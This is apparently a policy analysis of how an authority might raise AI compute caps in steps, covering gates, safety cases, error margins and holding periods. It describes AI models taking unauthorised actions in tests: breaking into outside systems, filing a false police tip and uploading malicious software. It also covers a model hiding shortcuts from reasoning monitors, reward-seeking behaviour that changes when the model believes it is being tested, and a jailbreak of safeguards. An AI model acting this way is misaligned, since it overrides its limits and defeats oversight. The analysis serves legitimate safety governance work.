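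*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* says the October 2024 version required a comprehensive assessment after six months or after effective compute had grown more than fourfold. If raw compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute quadruples in about five months, so the two triggers would nearly coincide. The compute trigger becomes more useful if progress speeds up. In the current policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, but 81-fold if AI doubles the pace of progress. Effective compute would then grow ninefold in six months instead of threefold.

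Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The version in force since July is built around Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and the protections in place, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set public goals. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold of risk, so it asks for strong arguments for safety instead. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

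Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It says that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A cap that applied to everyone would remove that concern, but an authority that adopted a fourfold step would still have the same difficulty with the buffer that Anthropic had in 2024.

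## What must be shown before the next step?

A gate is harder to get right than an ordinary safety test because it is used to approve a model that nobody has trained yet. Anthropic faced this difficulty with its sixfold buffer. An authority could ask a developer to show that its model lacks a dangerous capability, that the safeguards around the model hold, that independent reviewers accept a safety case, or that the estimated risk is below a stated number. These criteria run from narrowest to broadest, and the broader ones depend more on judgement.

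### Four kinds of criterion

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways the authority could test whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The one that takes the fewest resources compares the model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model already judged safe. This is little use after a step up in compute, because the new model will normally be stronger than any earlier one. A bottleneck assessment tests for one skill that a novice attacker would need and probably lack, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. A threat simulation has novices work through a stand-in for the whole process, some with the model's help and some without, and compares how often each group succeeds.

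To satisfy the authority, the trial must find only a small difference between the two groups and be large enough to rule out a large one. If 6 of 100 novices succeed with the model and 4 of 100 succeed without it, the measured gain is two percentage points. But the 95 per cent confidence interval extends to about eight points, so the model might triple the success rate.

It is probably too late to ask for proof that a model can't hack, now that two OpenAI models have beaten the Zero Energy network. An authority that permitted models of this strength would have to rely on safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and security for the weights.

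METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for company policies, gives examples of what such safeguards should achieve. Before outside release, they should keep malicious users from getting meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. Security should stop most cybercrime groups and insiders from stealing the weights, since a thief could run the model without its filters. For models that can automate AI research, security should withstand even the top-priority operations of state hackers. The authority could accept a filter if a skilled team that knew exactly how it worked spent several weeks attacking it and got no usable instructions past it. After the July break-ins, the authority would also want a test in which a copy of the model is told to try to escape and the monitoring has to catch it.

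A safety case combines such results into an argument for one overall claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the nuclear and aviation industries already use them, and that writing the argument out in full makes its weak points easier to find. For a pilot run at 10^27 FLOP, the overall claim might be that the run will not cause a catastrophe before the final tests are complete. It would depend on narrower claims: the model can't leave the data centre, thieves can't get in, testers would notice a dangerous ability by the next checkpoint, and the operators would then stop the run. The authority would accept the case if independent reviewers, assigned to look for flaws, found no unsupported claim that the conclusion depended on.

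For models that automate AI research, METR allows a developer to base its safety case on arguing that the model could not do serious harm if it tried (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), or that it would not try (alignment). The inability and control arguments draw on the capability and safeguard tests just described. The alignment argument needs evidence about the model's aims, which no existing test can supply. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) would require an affirmative safety case at formal checkpoints between stages of development, which would work much like gates.

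Finally, the authority could ask several assessors to estimate the probability that the next step will cause a catastrophe, and approve the step only if their combined estimate was below, say, 0.1 per cent. The assessors would draw on the same tests and safety cases, but would also have to estimate the risk from anything the tests might have missed.

### From the tested model to the next one

METR's template includes a "pre-scaleup safety case", a rule close to what a stepwise scheme needs. Before training its leading model further, a developer must argue from test results, scaling laws and records of the model's behaviour that the next increase will not cross a hazardous threshold, unless the necessary protections are already in place. It must also justify how large an increase would be safe. A third party must approve the argument, and the developer may not train beyond the approved amount.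 METR wrote the template for companies behind the frontier and warns that these measures may be inadequate for the leading ones.

A forecast of this kind gives a range, and the gate should use the dangerous end of it. The distance between the permitted level and the level thought dangerous is the safety margin. It has to cover what the testers failed to bring out of the current model, errors in predicting the next one, and improvements to that model after its training ends. In effective compute, the calculation is:

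permitted level = estimated danger level ÷ (elicitation allowance × forecast allowance × improvement allowance)

Suppose the authority thinks the danger begins at 10^28 FLOP of effective compute. Its testers have followed METR's template and tried as hard as a malicious actor with the weights would, by fine-tuning the model on harmful tasks and running several copies together. Even so, the authority suspects that a real attacker could match the test results with a model trained on half the effective compute. The elicitation allowance is therefore 2. Better software tools and further training could make the finished model stronger before its next scheduled test, so the authority allows another factor of 2 for improvement. (A model that kept learning while in use, like the one in dispute in *AI 2040*, would make this allowance very hard to set.)

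Forecast error needs the largest allowance. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. At the growth rates used in the previous section, effective compute rises thirtyfold a year, or about sevenfold in seven months. With a forecast allowance of 7, the total margin is 2 × 7 × 2 = 28, and the permitted level is 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This would allow a threefold step from a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but not a tenfold one.

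Multiplying the three allowances is the safer rule because the errors are probably not independent. For instance, a new way of organising several copies of a model could expose abilities the testers had missed and also strengthen every model already in use. A developer could object that all three errors are unlikely to reach their full size at once. If they were independent, a standard method would be to square their logarithms, add the squares and take the square root. This would reduce the margin to about 9 and raise the permitted level to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, so the tenfold step would pass. Neither method covers a mistake in the danger level itself, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

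The authority can reduce the forecast allowance by testing during the pilot run, because each forecast then only has to reach the next checkpoint. It can also get an earlier warning by testing easier tasks that a model would have to manage before it could carry out the dangerous act. METR recommends this approach, reasoning that a model that can't do the easier tasks, even after serious effort by the testers, very likely lacks the dangerous ability too.

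Safeguards also need a margin, because a monitor that catches the current model may not catch a stronger one. Human experts could stand in for the stronger model by trying to get forbidden actions past the monitor more skillfully than the current model can.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Many of these tests produce a count of failures, and the best result is none at all. How much that proves depends on the number of trials. If a safeguard fails with probability p each time and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is:

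chance of no failures = (1 − p)^n

A safeguard that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 0.99^300, or about 0.049, probability of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. So 300 clean trials show, with about 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound at this confidence level after n clean trials is 3 ÷ n. Showing a rate below 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, and showing one below one in a million takes about three million.

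Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is good enough depends on how often people use the model and whether they can undo the harm. If a million users a day each gave the model one task, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. Attackers can also keep trying, and one with a 1 per cent chance of getting past a filter would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Those attempts would cost $5,000 at $50 each, the estimated cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy.

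The trials must also be independent. If testers run 30 scenarios ten times each, and the ten results for a scenario always agree, they have only 30 independent trials and a bound of about 10 per cent. The bound also weakens if a developer may repeat the test until it gets a clean result.

The failure rate measured in the 300 trials applies to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way there. If the model can tell testing from ordinary use and acts differently, its failure rate in use could be anything, even after three million trials without a failure. The authority would then need other evidence, such as records of how the developer trained the model or an examination of its internal computations.

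### How good the tests are

Many tests have become too easy to show what a model can't do. A low score on a hard test puts an upper bound on ability, but a score near the top doesn't. METR uses a set of timed software tasks to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on more than 80 per cent of the set. METR's estimate was 12 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval extended to 60 hours because the set contained so few tasks that the model couldn't do. An authority that wanted to forbid models above 24 hours could not have told whether Opus 4.6 exceeded the limit.

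Anthropic had a similar problem with the same model, Opus 4.6, which reached the top of the tests it had used to rule out dangerous abilities in earlier models. To decide whether the model could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers, and they said no. Their opinion is useful, but a government should not raise the cap based on a survey of the applicant's staff.

Harder tests require a lot of specialist work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours, and the next model may pass the test soon after testers finish. Trials with human volunteers give better evidence of real danger but can take months. A halt would help with both problems because testers could build the next set of tests while the compute cap stayed fixed. Before raising the cap, the authority would need to finish a test that the current model clearly fails, or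 it would have no upper bound on the next model's abilities.

Testers can also read a model's written reasoning, since a model that plans to cheat often mentions it there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that made this evidence less reliable. A penalty for taking shortcuts (satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the proportion of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

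Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also says that signs of shortcuts in the finished solutions rose by 26 per cent. If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2). An inspector who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would still have reported a large improvement.

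This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The difference suggests that a developer that wants credit for clean reasoning at the gate should have to show, from its training records, that no grader rewarded or penalised that reasoning.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with relying on good behaviour as evidence. During reinforcement learning, a model can learn to do what its developer wants or what it thinks the grader will reward. When these coincide, both kinds of model behave identically and get the same scores.

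To tell them apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed the two. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The researchers used training to instil the beliefs because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test.

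The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, with about 300 trials for each. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87 per cent of the time in the first case and 9 per cent in the second. A tester who saw only the second case would have thought the late version more honest than the early one.

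These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, and the size of the trend varied between tests. The trend is still bad for a stepwise scheme, because developers are increasing reinforcement learning and larger models may get more of it. The authority could run the same experiment before approving the next step. If a model behaved well whatever it believed about the grader, that would be much stronger evidence than a high score on an ordinary test. Testers would need permission to retrain copies of the model, preferably including versions saved at several points in training.

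### A ceiling on estimated risk

Regulating risk directly is one of the AI Futures Project's four options for slowing American developers. For example, a rule could require each company to stay below a 1 per cent existential risk per month, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses power to AI. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk for a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates.

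The 1 per cent figure is an estimate of what the United States could achieve alone, not a level of risk judged acceptable. In the project's illustration, assessors expect 18 months at full speed between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 per cent. They think that with the ceiling in place, the country could reduce that chance to about 40 per cent and stay ahead of China. Divided among three companies, that comes to roughly 1 per cent per company per month.

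A monthly ceiling on risk holds down the total only over a short period. Three companies that each run a 1 per cent monthly risk reach a combined risk of 40 per cent in about 17 months. But slowing down is meant to lengthen the period, and the project thinks the United States could gain about a year. Over 30 months, the same ceiling would permit a total risk of about 60 per cent. An authority that raised a cap in steps would do better to set a limit on total risk and divide it among the steps. With a total of 1 per cent and three steps, each step could carry about a third of a per cent.

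The project calls its own figure of 1 per cent a month "enormously high" and compares it with a US Federal Aviation Administration rule that limits the chance of a catastrophic failure condition to one in a billion per flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so 1 per cent a month is about 14 in a million per hour. That is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be far worse.

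The evidence behind the two numbers is also very different. By the rule of thumb for trials with no failures, testing alone would take three billion flight-hours to support the aviation figure. Engineers can instead calculate it from the measured failure rates of individual parts. Nobody has comparable rates for an AI takeover, so assessors would largely be giving their opinions. They might even be estimating different things, because one could date a takeover from when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, and another from much later, when a billion people are dead. Averaging their estimates would also hide disagreement. If three equally weighted assessors say 0.1, 1 and 20 per cent, the average is about 7 per cent, which none of them believes.

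The AI Futures Project itself raises several objections. Companies would press assessors for low risk estimates. A government could use the system to punish a company it disliked, because nobody can prove that such a judgement was biased. A limit on compute, by contrast, applies equally to everyone. A ceiling on near-term risk also gives companies little reason to pay for long-term safety research.

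The project still considers this the best option if assessors do it well, because it gives companies credit for precautions, which a compute limit does not. A company could lower its estimated risk by choosing a less efficient but safer training method, or by preparing a plan in case a run produces a more capable model than expected. Under an international halt, the main reason for accepting a risk as high as 1 per cent would be much weaker, because China would be bound by the same cap. The authority could aim for a far lower risk, but its assessors would be no better at distinguishing a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent. It would be safer to use high estimates to block the next step than to rely on low ones to approve it.

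### Who has to prove it

Much of this evidence will be inconclusive, so the result at a gate will often depend on who has the burden of proof. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, contrast two positions. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, so he wants tests that would persuade them and the public beyond doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted the 2023 treaty for a compute cap, want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

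Righetti's position suits the present law, which sets no cap on training. After a halt, however, the cap stays where it is until somebody makes the case for raising it. The developer is better placed to do so because it has the training records and the saved versions of the model. But the developer can also choose which evidence to present, so the authority should run the decisive tests itself and have access to everything else.

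Righetti also points out that a model that can't answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but a model that answers them well is not necessarily dangerous. Whoever bears the burden of proof, cheap tests can therefore be used to clear weak models, but not to show that strong ones are dangerous. If developers bear the burden, a developer whose model scores high on a cheap test can't take the next step until a more expensive trial settles the question. Developers of some harmless models will wait months for that trial.

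The authority also has to decide how much proof is enough. Scholefield and colleagues cite a statement by the AI Security Institute that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe, so an authority that required certainty could not approve the next step. METR's template requires the protections unless there is "reasonably strong evidence" that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Two governments could easily disagree about what counts as reasonably strong. They would be more likely to agree on figures before either had a model waiting for approval. For example, they could require the upper end of the 95 per cent interval in a novice trial to be below five percentage points.

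Under that rule, the trial with 6 successes in one group and 4 in the other would leave the cap unchanged, even though the measured difference was small. The developer could then pay for a trial with 900 people in each group. If the success rates stayed the same, the interval would extend to about four points, and the model would pass.

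## How long should each level be held?

The imaginary authority holds each cap for twelve months, a round figure not based on any calculation. A better figure would depend on what the time is for. Testers may need time to finish their work, researchers to study the new models, and institutions to adapt. The authority may also want to watch the models in real use before it allows larger ones.

### Four uses of the same months

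Testing is the easiest part to schedule. The earlier example allows three months for the final tests. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* would give the regulator six months, or less if its staff could do reliable work faster.

Research has no natural end. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July 2026 and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation. Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew that reading. Its researchers had rerun the models from partway through the incidents, changed the evidence they saw and examined their internal activity, and had concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. They found no single root cause, and METR's outside investigation,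 set at eight weeks with an option to extend, was still to come. By then Anthropic was testing two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for the same behaviour.

Institutions adapt at different speeds. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a month after Anthropic's first disclosure, the company had a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Legislatures are slower, and most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. Some of this work can begin before the dwell time starts. In *Rolling Thresholds*, companies register their plans before training, which gives policymakers early notice.

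The four periods can overlap, so the authority doesn't need to add all four together. But testers should finish before a model goes into wide use, and nobody can observe that use until it starts. The shortest sensible dwell time is therefore the testing period plus the longest of the other three.

### Thirty million conversations

Real use can reveal harms too rare for any test to find. Showing that a harm occurs in fewer than one in ten million conversations takes about 30 million conversations without that harm, by the rule of thumb for trials without a failure. How long that takes depends on who has access. The volumes in this table are invented.

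| Who uses the model | Conversations a day | Time to reach 30 million | Time if reviewers notice one harm in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | 100,000 | 300 days | 8 years |
| Selected partners | 1 million | 30 days | 300 days |
| The general public | 100 million | 7 hours | 3 days |

The last column matters because a conversation counts as clean only if reviewers would have noticed any harm in it. If they catch one harm in ten, the authority needs ten times as many conversations to establish the same bound.

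Some harms also take time to come to light. A conversation from yesterday is weak evidence of safety if people usually discover the harm three months later. Adding this delay gives:

watching period = 3 ÷ (target rate × share noticed × conversations per day) + detection lag

For a popular model, the detection lag accounts for almost all of the holding period. If the model is in public use and one harm in ten is noticed, the first part of the period lasts three days. A 90-day lag brings the total to 93 days, and a tenfold increase in users would shorten that by less than three days.

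Counting conversations doesn't work for harms that build up over many of them. If users take six months to become dangerously dependent on a chatbot, nobody can observe that in the first week, even with a billion users. The bound also assumes that future use will resemble past use. If a criminal group needs four months to build an attack around a new model, the attack will not appear in the first month's figures.

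Even with a successful result, a harm rate just under one in ten million would mean nearly ten cases a day at 100 million daily conversations. That may be tolerable for bad advice that a user can ignore, but not for help with a biological weapon, so the authority would have to rule out the worst harms before release.

### How long unintended actions go unnoticed

Anthropic's disclosures give some idea of how long problems can take to be detected. On 18 July 2026, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then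 found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a token or fee requirement that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

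Most of the cases came from a transcript review that began in July. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the reviewers started with cybersecurity tests and looked for the most serious incidents first, then widened the search to milder ones. They had not finished by October. Anthropic did not say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. It switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

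The longest known lag between an incident and its discovery is about seven months. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, and Anthropic found out in August. Anthropic had held the relevant transcript all along, but its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed the set that contained it. Staff came across that set while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious.

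These lags partly reflect when Anthropic started looking. If the new classifier had been running from the first day, it might have stopped the same actions within seconds. But Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and these would have missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and the monitors, like the model, treated the situation as one. An authority could reasonably assume a lag of three to seven months until developers had a record of finding problems sooner.

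Problems could take longer to discover in customers' use than in a developer's own tests, because privacy rules may prevent the developer from reading every transcript, as it can in its tests. They could also be discovered sooner, because customers complain. The operator of one link-shortening service contacted Anthropic, but the Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for 81 days without knowing what it was.

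### Models that improve after release

While the cap stays fixed, the models below it can become more capable without further training, because users write better instructions, connect the models to new tools and build software that lets several copies work together. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much such software can matter.

Those scores don't show how soon outsiders would find a better setup, which might take a week for a popular programming task and a year for an obscure laboratory procedure. *Rolling Thresholds* lists this kind of improvement as an unsolved problem and raises the question of whether a regulator should approve how a company uses a model as well as the model itself.

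Users can also find ways round a model's safeguards. On 12 June 2026, three days after the general release of Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to ban foreign nationals from using that model and one other. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it suspended access to both models for all customers, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use*. A flaw that many people are trying to find can surface within days, whereas the January incident took seven months to discover.

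A single round of tests at the start of the dwell time is therefore not enough. The safety margin's allowance for improvement also becomes harder to defend as the interval between tests grows. The authority could repeat its tests every three months with the best tools then in public use. The last round, just before the next step, would show how strong the current models had become.

### The price of another six months

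Waiting also has a downside, because it would make the next step larger than its raw compute suggests. Under a fixed cap on raw compute, better algorithms alone would raise effective compute about 2.4-fold in six months at the sixfold annual rate. Companies could also use the time to generate training data and save it for later, which the AI Futures Project names as one of the biggest weaknesses of its simplest pause.

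Adding six months to each of three cycles would also delay the third level by a year and a half, along with any medical or scientific benefits of models trained at that level. Countries and companies that expected those benefits would have more reason to leave the agreement. *Rolling Thresholds* calls for a pace fast enough that countries outside the scheme see little point in an expensive attempt to overtake it.

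A country acting alone has much less time. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It thinks China would take longer than that, roughly a year, to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American models and algorithms. By that estimate, the United States would lose its whole lead by holding one level for twelve months. The project expects an international agreement to provide years, and possibly decades.

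### Calendar, minimum or evidence

Under a fixed calendar, the cap rises on a known date unless something goes wrong. *Rolling Thresholds* proposes this approach and argues that a published tempo makes a temporary pause less likely to become permanent. Companies can plan their data centres around the schedule, and the regulator can't stall because the plan requires it to answer on time. The main weakness is that testers have to fit their work to the date, as Anthropic's did under its original three-month interval. The paper leaves open whether the regulator should be able to change a threshold if it gives enough notice.

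An evidence-based period keeps the cap in place until developers have met a list of conditions. Anthropic used a small version of this after the summer's incidents. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that teams Anthropic had moved to other work had to meet security criteria before they could return to their old roles. This approach avoids wasting months when the evidence comes in quickly. But a condition such as "no serious incident" is easiest to meet when nobody is looking for incidents. In July, for example, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it knew of no serious incident from January.

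A minimum period deals with that problem by preventing a step before slow harms have had time to surface, and the gate can still extend the wait if the results are bad. The imaginary authority uses both, and the figures above suggest that its twelve-month minimum is about right. Three months of testing and a seven-month detection lag leave two months to act on problems found late. If developers could show from past cases that they find problems within three months, the minimum could fall to about eight months.

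The authority should also be able to pause the minimum holding period. If a developer's monitoring fails for six weeks, or a company withdraws its model as Anthropic did with Fable 5, that time provides no evidence about real use and should not count towards the minimum.

### When the clock starts

In the earlier example, the one-year dwell time starts when the cap rises, so it gives less evidence than it seems to. A developer that begins its 290-day run that day will finish with 75 days left, too few for three months of tests. For most of the year, the only finished model at the new level would be the one from the pilot run. Researchers could study it closely but would learn little about how other companies' methods behave at that level.

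Starting the holding period when developers first use a model internally would burden the public least. It would also cover one of the most dangerous uses of a model, which is helping to build its successor. However, a developer's staff may be too few to reveal rare harms, as the table shows, and they seldom misuse a model the way criminals would.

A limited release gives a wider range of users access to the model. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already release some models to selected partners first. A partner such as a hospital or a bank can find faults that the developer's staff would miss, but partners chosen because they are trustworthy reveal little about how others might misuse the model.

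General release gives the best evidence but exposes the most people to risk. If the holding period began only at general release, companies would have a reason to release early so that the cap would rise sooner. The authority could remove that incentive by setting the release date itself, after the final tests. It should also require companies to serve the model from their own computers during the holding period. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in a day, but if the weights had been released, nobody could have recalled the copies.

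A sensible arrangement would use all three stages and start the minimum period at general release, once models from at least two developers had passed. Time spent in the earlier stages would count towards research and testing but not towards the watching period. For models too dangerous to release, the authority would have to rely on internal and partner use and accept either a much longer wait or a weaker bound on rare harms.

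### Nine months before a model may help build the next

The AI Futures Project proposes letting companies train and sell new models as usual, but allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to carry out or assist AI research and development. Nine months is the project's best guess, and is about twenty times as long as the fourteen-day wait that Anthropic set itself.

The rule is meant to delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its own aims on to the next model. It would probably also mean that the public used each model before its developer used it for research, the reverse of the usual order. A fault like January's, which took seven months to surface, could then be found before the model helped design its successor.

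A fixed delay also has more effect when progress is fast. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, the newest model has about 13 times the effective compute of one nine months old. If it grows 900-fold a year, the newest model has more than 160 times as much. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development therefore have less reason to oppose the rule, because they should expect it to do little harm.

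The project used a model to compare the nine-month rule with another of its options, in which companies must use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. The nine-month rule allowed faster progress at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. That is the better pattern by the project's reasoning, because mistakes at higher levels are more dangerous and stronger models can do more useful safety work during the extra time. The project still ranks both options below a well-run ceiling on estimated risk.

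To enforce the rule, auditors would need to see what each model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. The authority would also have to define when training ends, because companies keep training models after release. If small updates did not restart the nine months, a developer could train an old model on a new one's outputs and keep the old date. But if every update restarted the nine months, companies might delay security fixes to avoid losing a research tool. The authority could exempt updates below a small compute limit if they contained no material from a newer model.

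## What happens when a model fails?

If a model fails in the hypothetical cycle, its developer must stop the run and lock away the weights, and the cap stays where it is. That response would be excessive if the test went wrong because a server crashed, and too weak if thieves had already copied the weights. A workable fallback rule needs several levels of response, each with its own condition for moving on.

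### From a repeated test to deletion

| Response | Failure that warrants it | What permits movement again |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test | A fault in the test itself | A valid result on the corrected test |
| Repair and resubmit | A specific gap in a safeguard, such as a filter that one kind of request gets past | Independent testers confirm the repair and find no related gap |
| Restrict use | An ability that is dangerous in the wrong hands, in a model that otherwise behaves as intended | Safeguards strong enough for wider access |
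| Hold the cap | A bad result that the developer can't explain, or tests that can't rule out danger at the next level | A new safety case and a pass at the full gate |
| Return to the previous cap | A danger found after the step, when several companies may already have such models | A fresh pass at the gate for the higher level |
| Stop all developers at that level | Evidence that the cause lies in the scale or in methods they share | Each developer shows that its own model lacks the fault |
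| Secure or delete the model | An escape attempt, or security too weak to protect the weights | Investigators explain and remove the cause; a deleted model does not return |

Ordering a return to the previous compute cap prevents new training runs at the higher level. Ordering all developers to stop also suspends training and use of the models they already have at that level. Neither order can recall a model whose weights are public.

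Deleting the failed model's weights destroys evidence that investigators need to explain the failure. One encrypted copy on machines with no network connection would preserve that evidence, but somebody could steal the copy. The authority should therefore order deletion only when it doubts that anyone can guard the weights. Even after deletion, the developer would know how to train the model again.

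Some failures need a faster response than a committee can give. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* considers a single project run by the US government, in which any staff member who suspects an imminent danger can have a training run halted at once. The request goes to one designated colleague, who doesn't interact with the model so that it can't talk them out of acting. Longer halts need approval from increasingly senior people, and training resumes only after the technical staff have presented a safety case to the board.

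OpenAI has adopted a similar default on a smaller scale. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert from its monitoring is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the activity it monitors.

### Repair in eighteen days

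The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how repair and resubmission can work. Researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than the old safeguards did. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

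The government gave no details of its concern in the order. A developer can't tell what would count as a repair if it doesn't know what went wrong, so an authority should state the failure in writing. The authority should also test beyond the reported fault, since blocking one technique is weak evidence that others will be blocked. *Safety Features* warns that hasty patches for bad behaviour can reinforce it, for example by teaching a model to deceive.

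Anthropic and several partners are drafting a severity scale for such bypasses. It covers how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs and how easily others could find it. An authority could use a similar scale to decide whether a repair is enough or whether to restrict the model in the meantime.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

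On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's hacking ability as the main reason. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

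The restriction applied only to customers. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version widely since 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review, and the company continued to develop later models. On 9 June it released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards that blocked the most dangerous uses, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. The public thus got a model of this class nine weeks after the April announcement.

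Anthropic chose this restriction itself. It states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it, and it still judged catastrophic risks to be low. No other developer had to adopt the restriction, and Anthropic could train a larger model the next day. After a failed gate, by contrast, the authority would have held the cap until the developer met a published condition. Restricting use can give defenders time, but it does little to prevent theft of the weights or limit what a model might do inside its developer's own systems.

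OpenAI's handling of Astra came closer to a held cap. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It had already stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the July break-ins, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Smaller pieces of work resumed one at a time as they met the stricter rules.

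By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. But it judged the safeguards sufficient to release the model with tighter limits on advanced cybersecurity work, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). So a model with a dangerous ability need not be held permanently if protections improve. However, OpenAI wrote many of the new requirements during the pause and decided for itself when it had met them. Under a stepwise scheme, the authority would have to set the conditions before a model failed and check for itself that they had been met.

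### Five attempts at the same test

A developer whose model fails will usually want to try again. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one wrong pass in n attempts = 1 − 0.9^n

If a test wrongly passes 10 per cent of dangerous models and each attempt is independent, a dangerous model has a 19 per cent chance of passing at least once in two attempts and a 41 per cent chance in five. To keep that chance at 10 per cent over five attempts, the authority would need a test that wrongly passes about 2 per cent of dangerous models each time.

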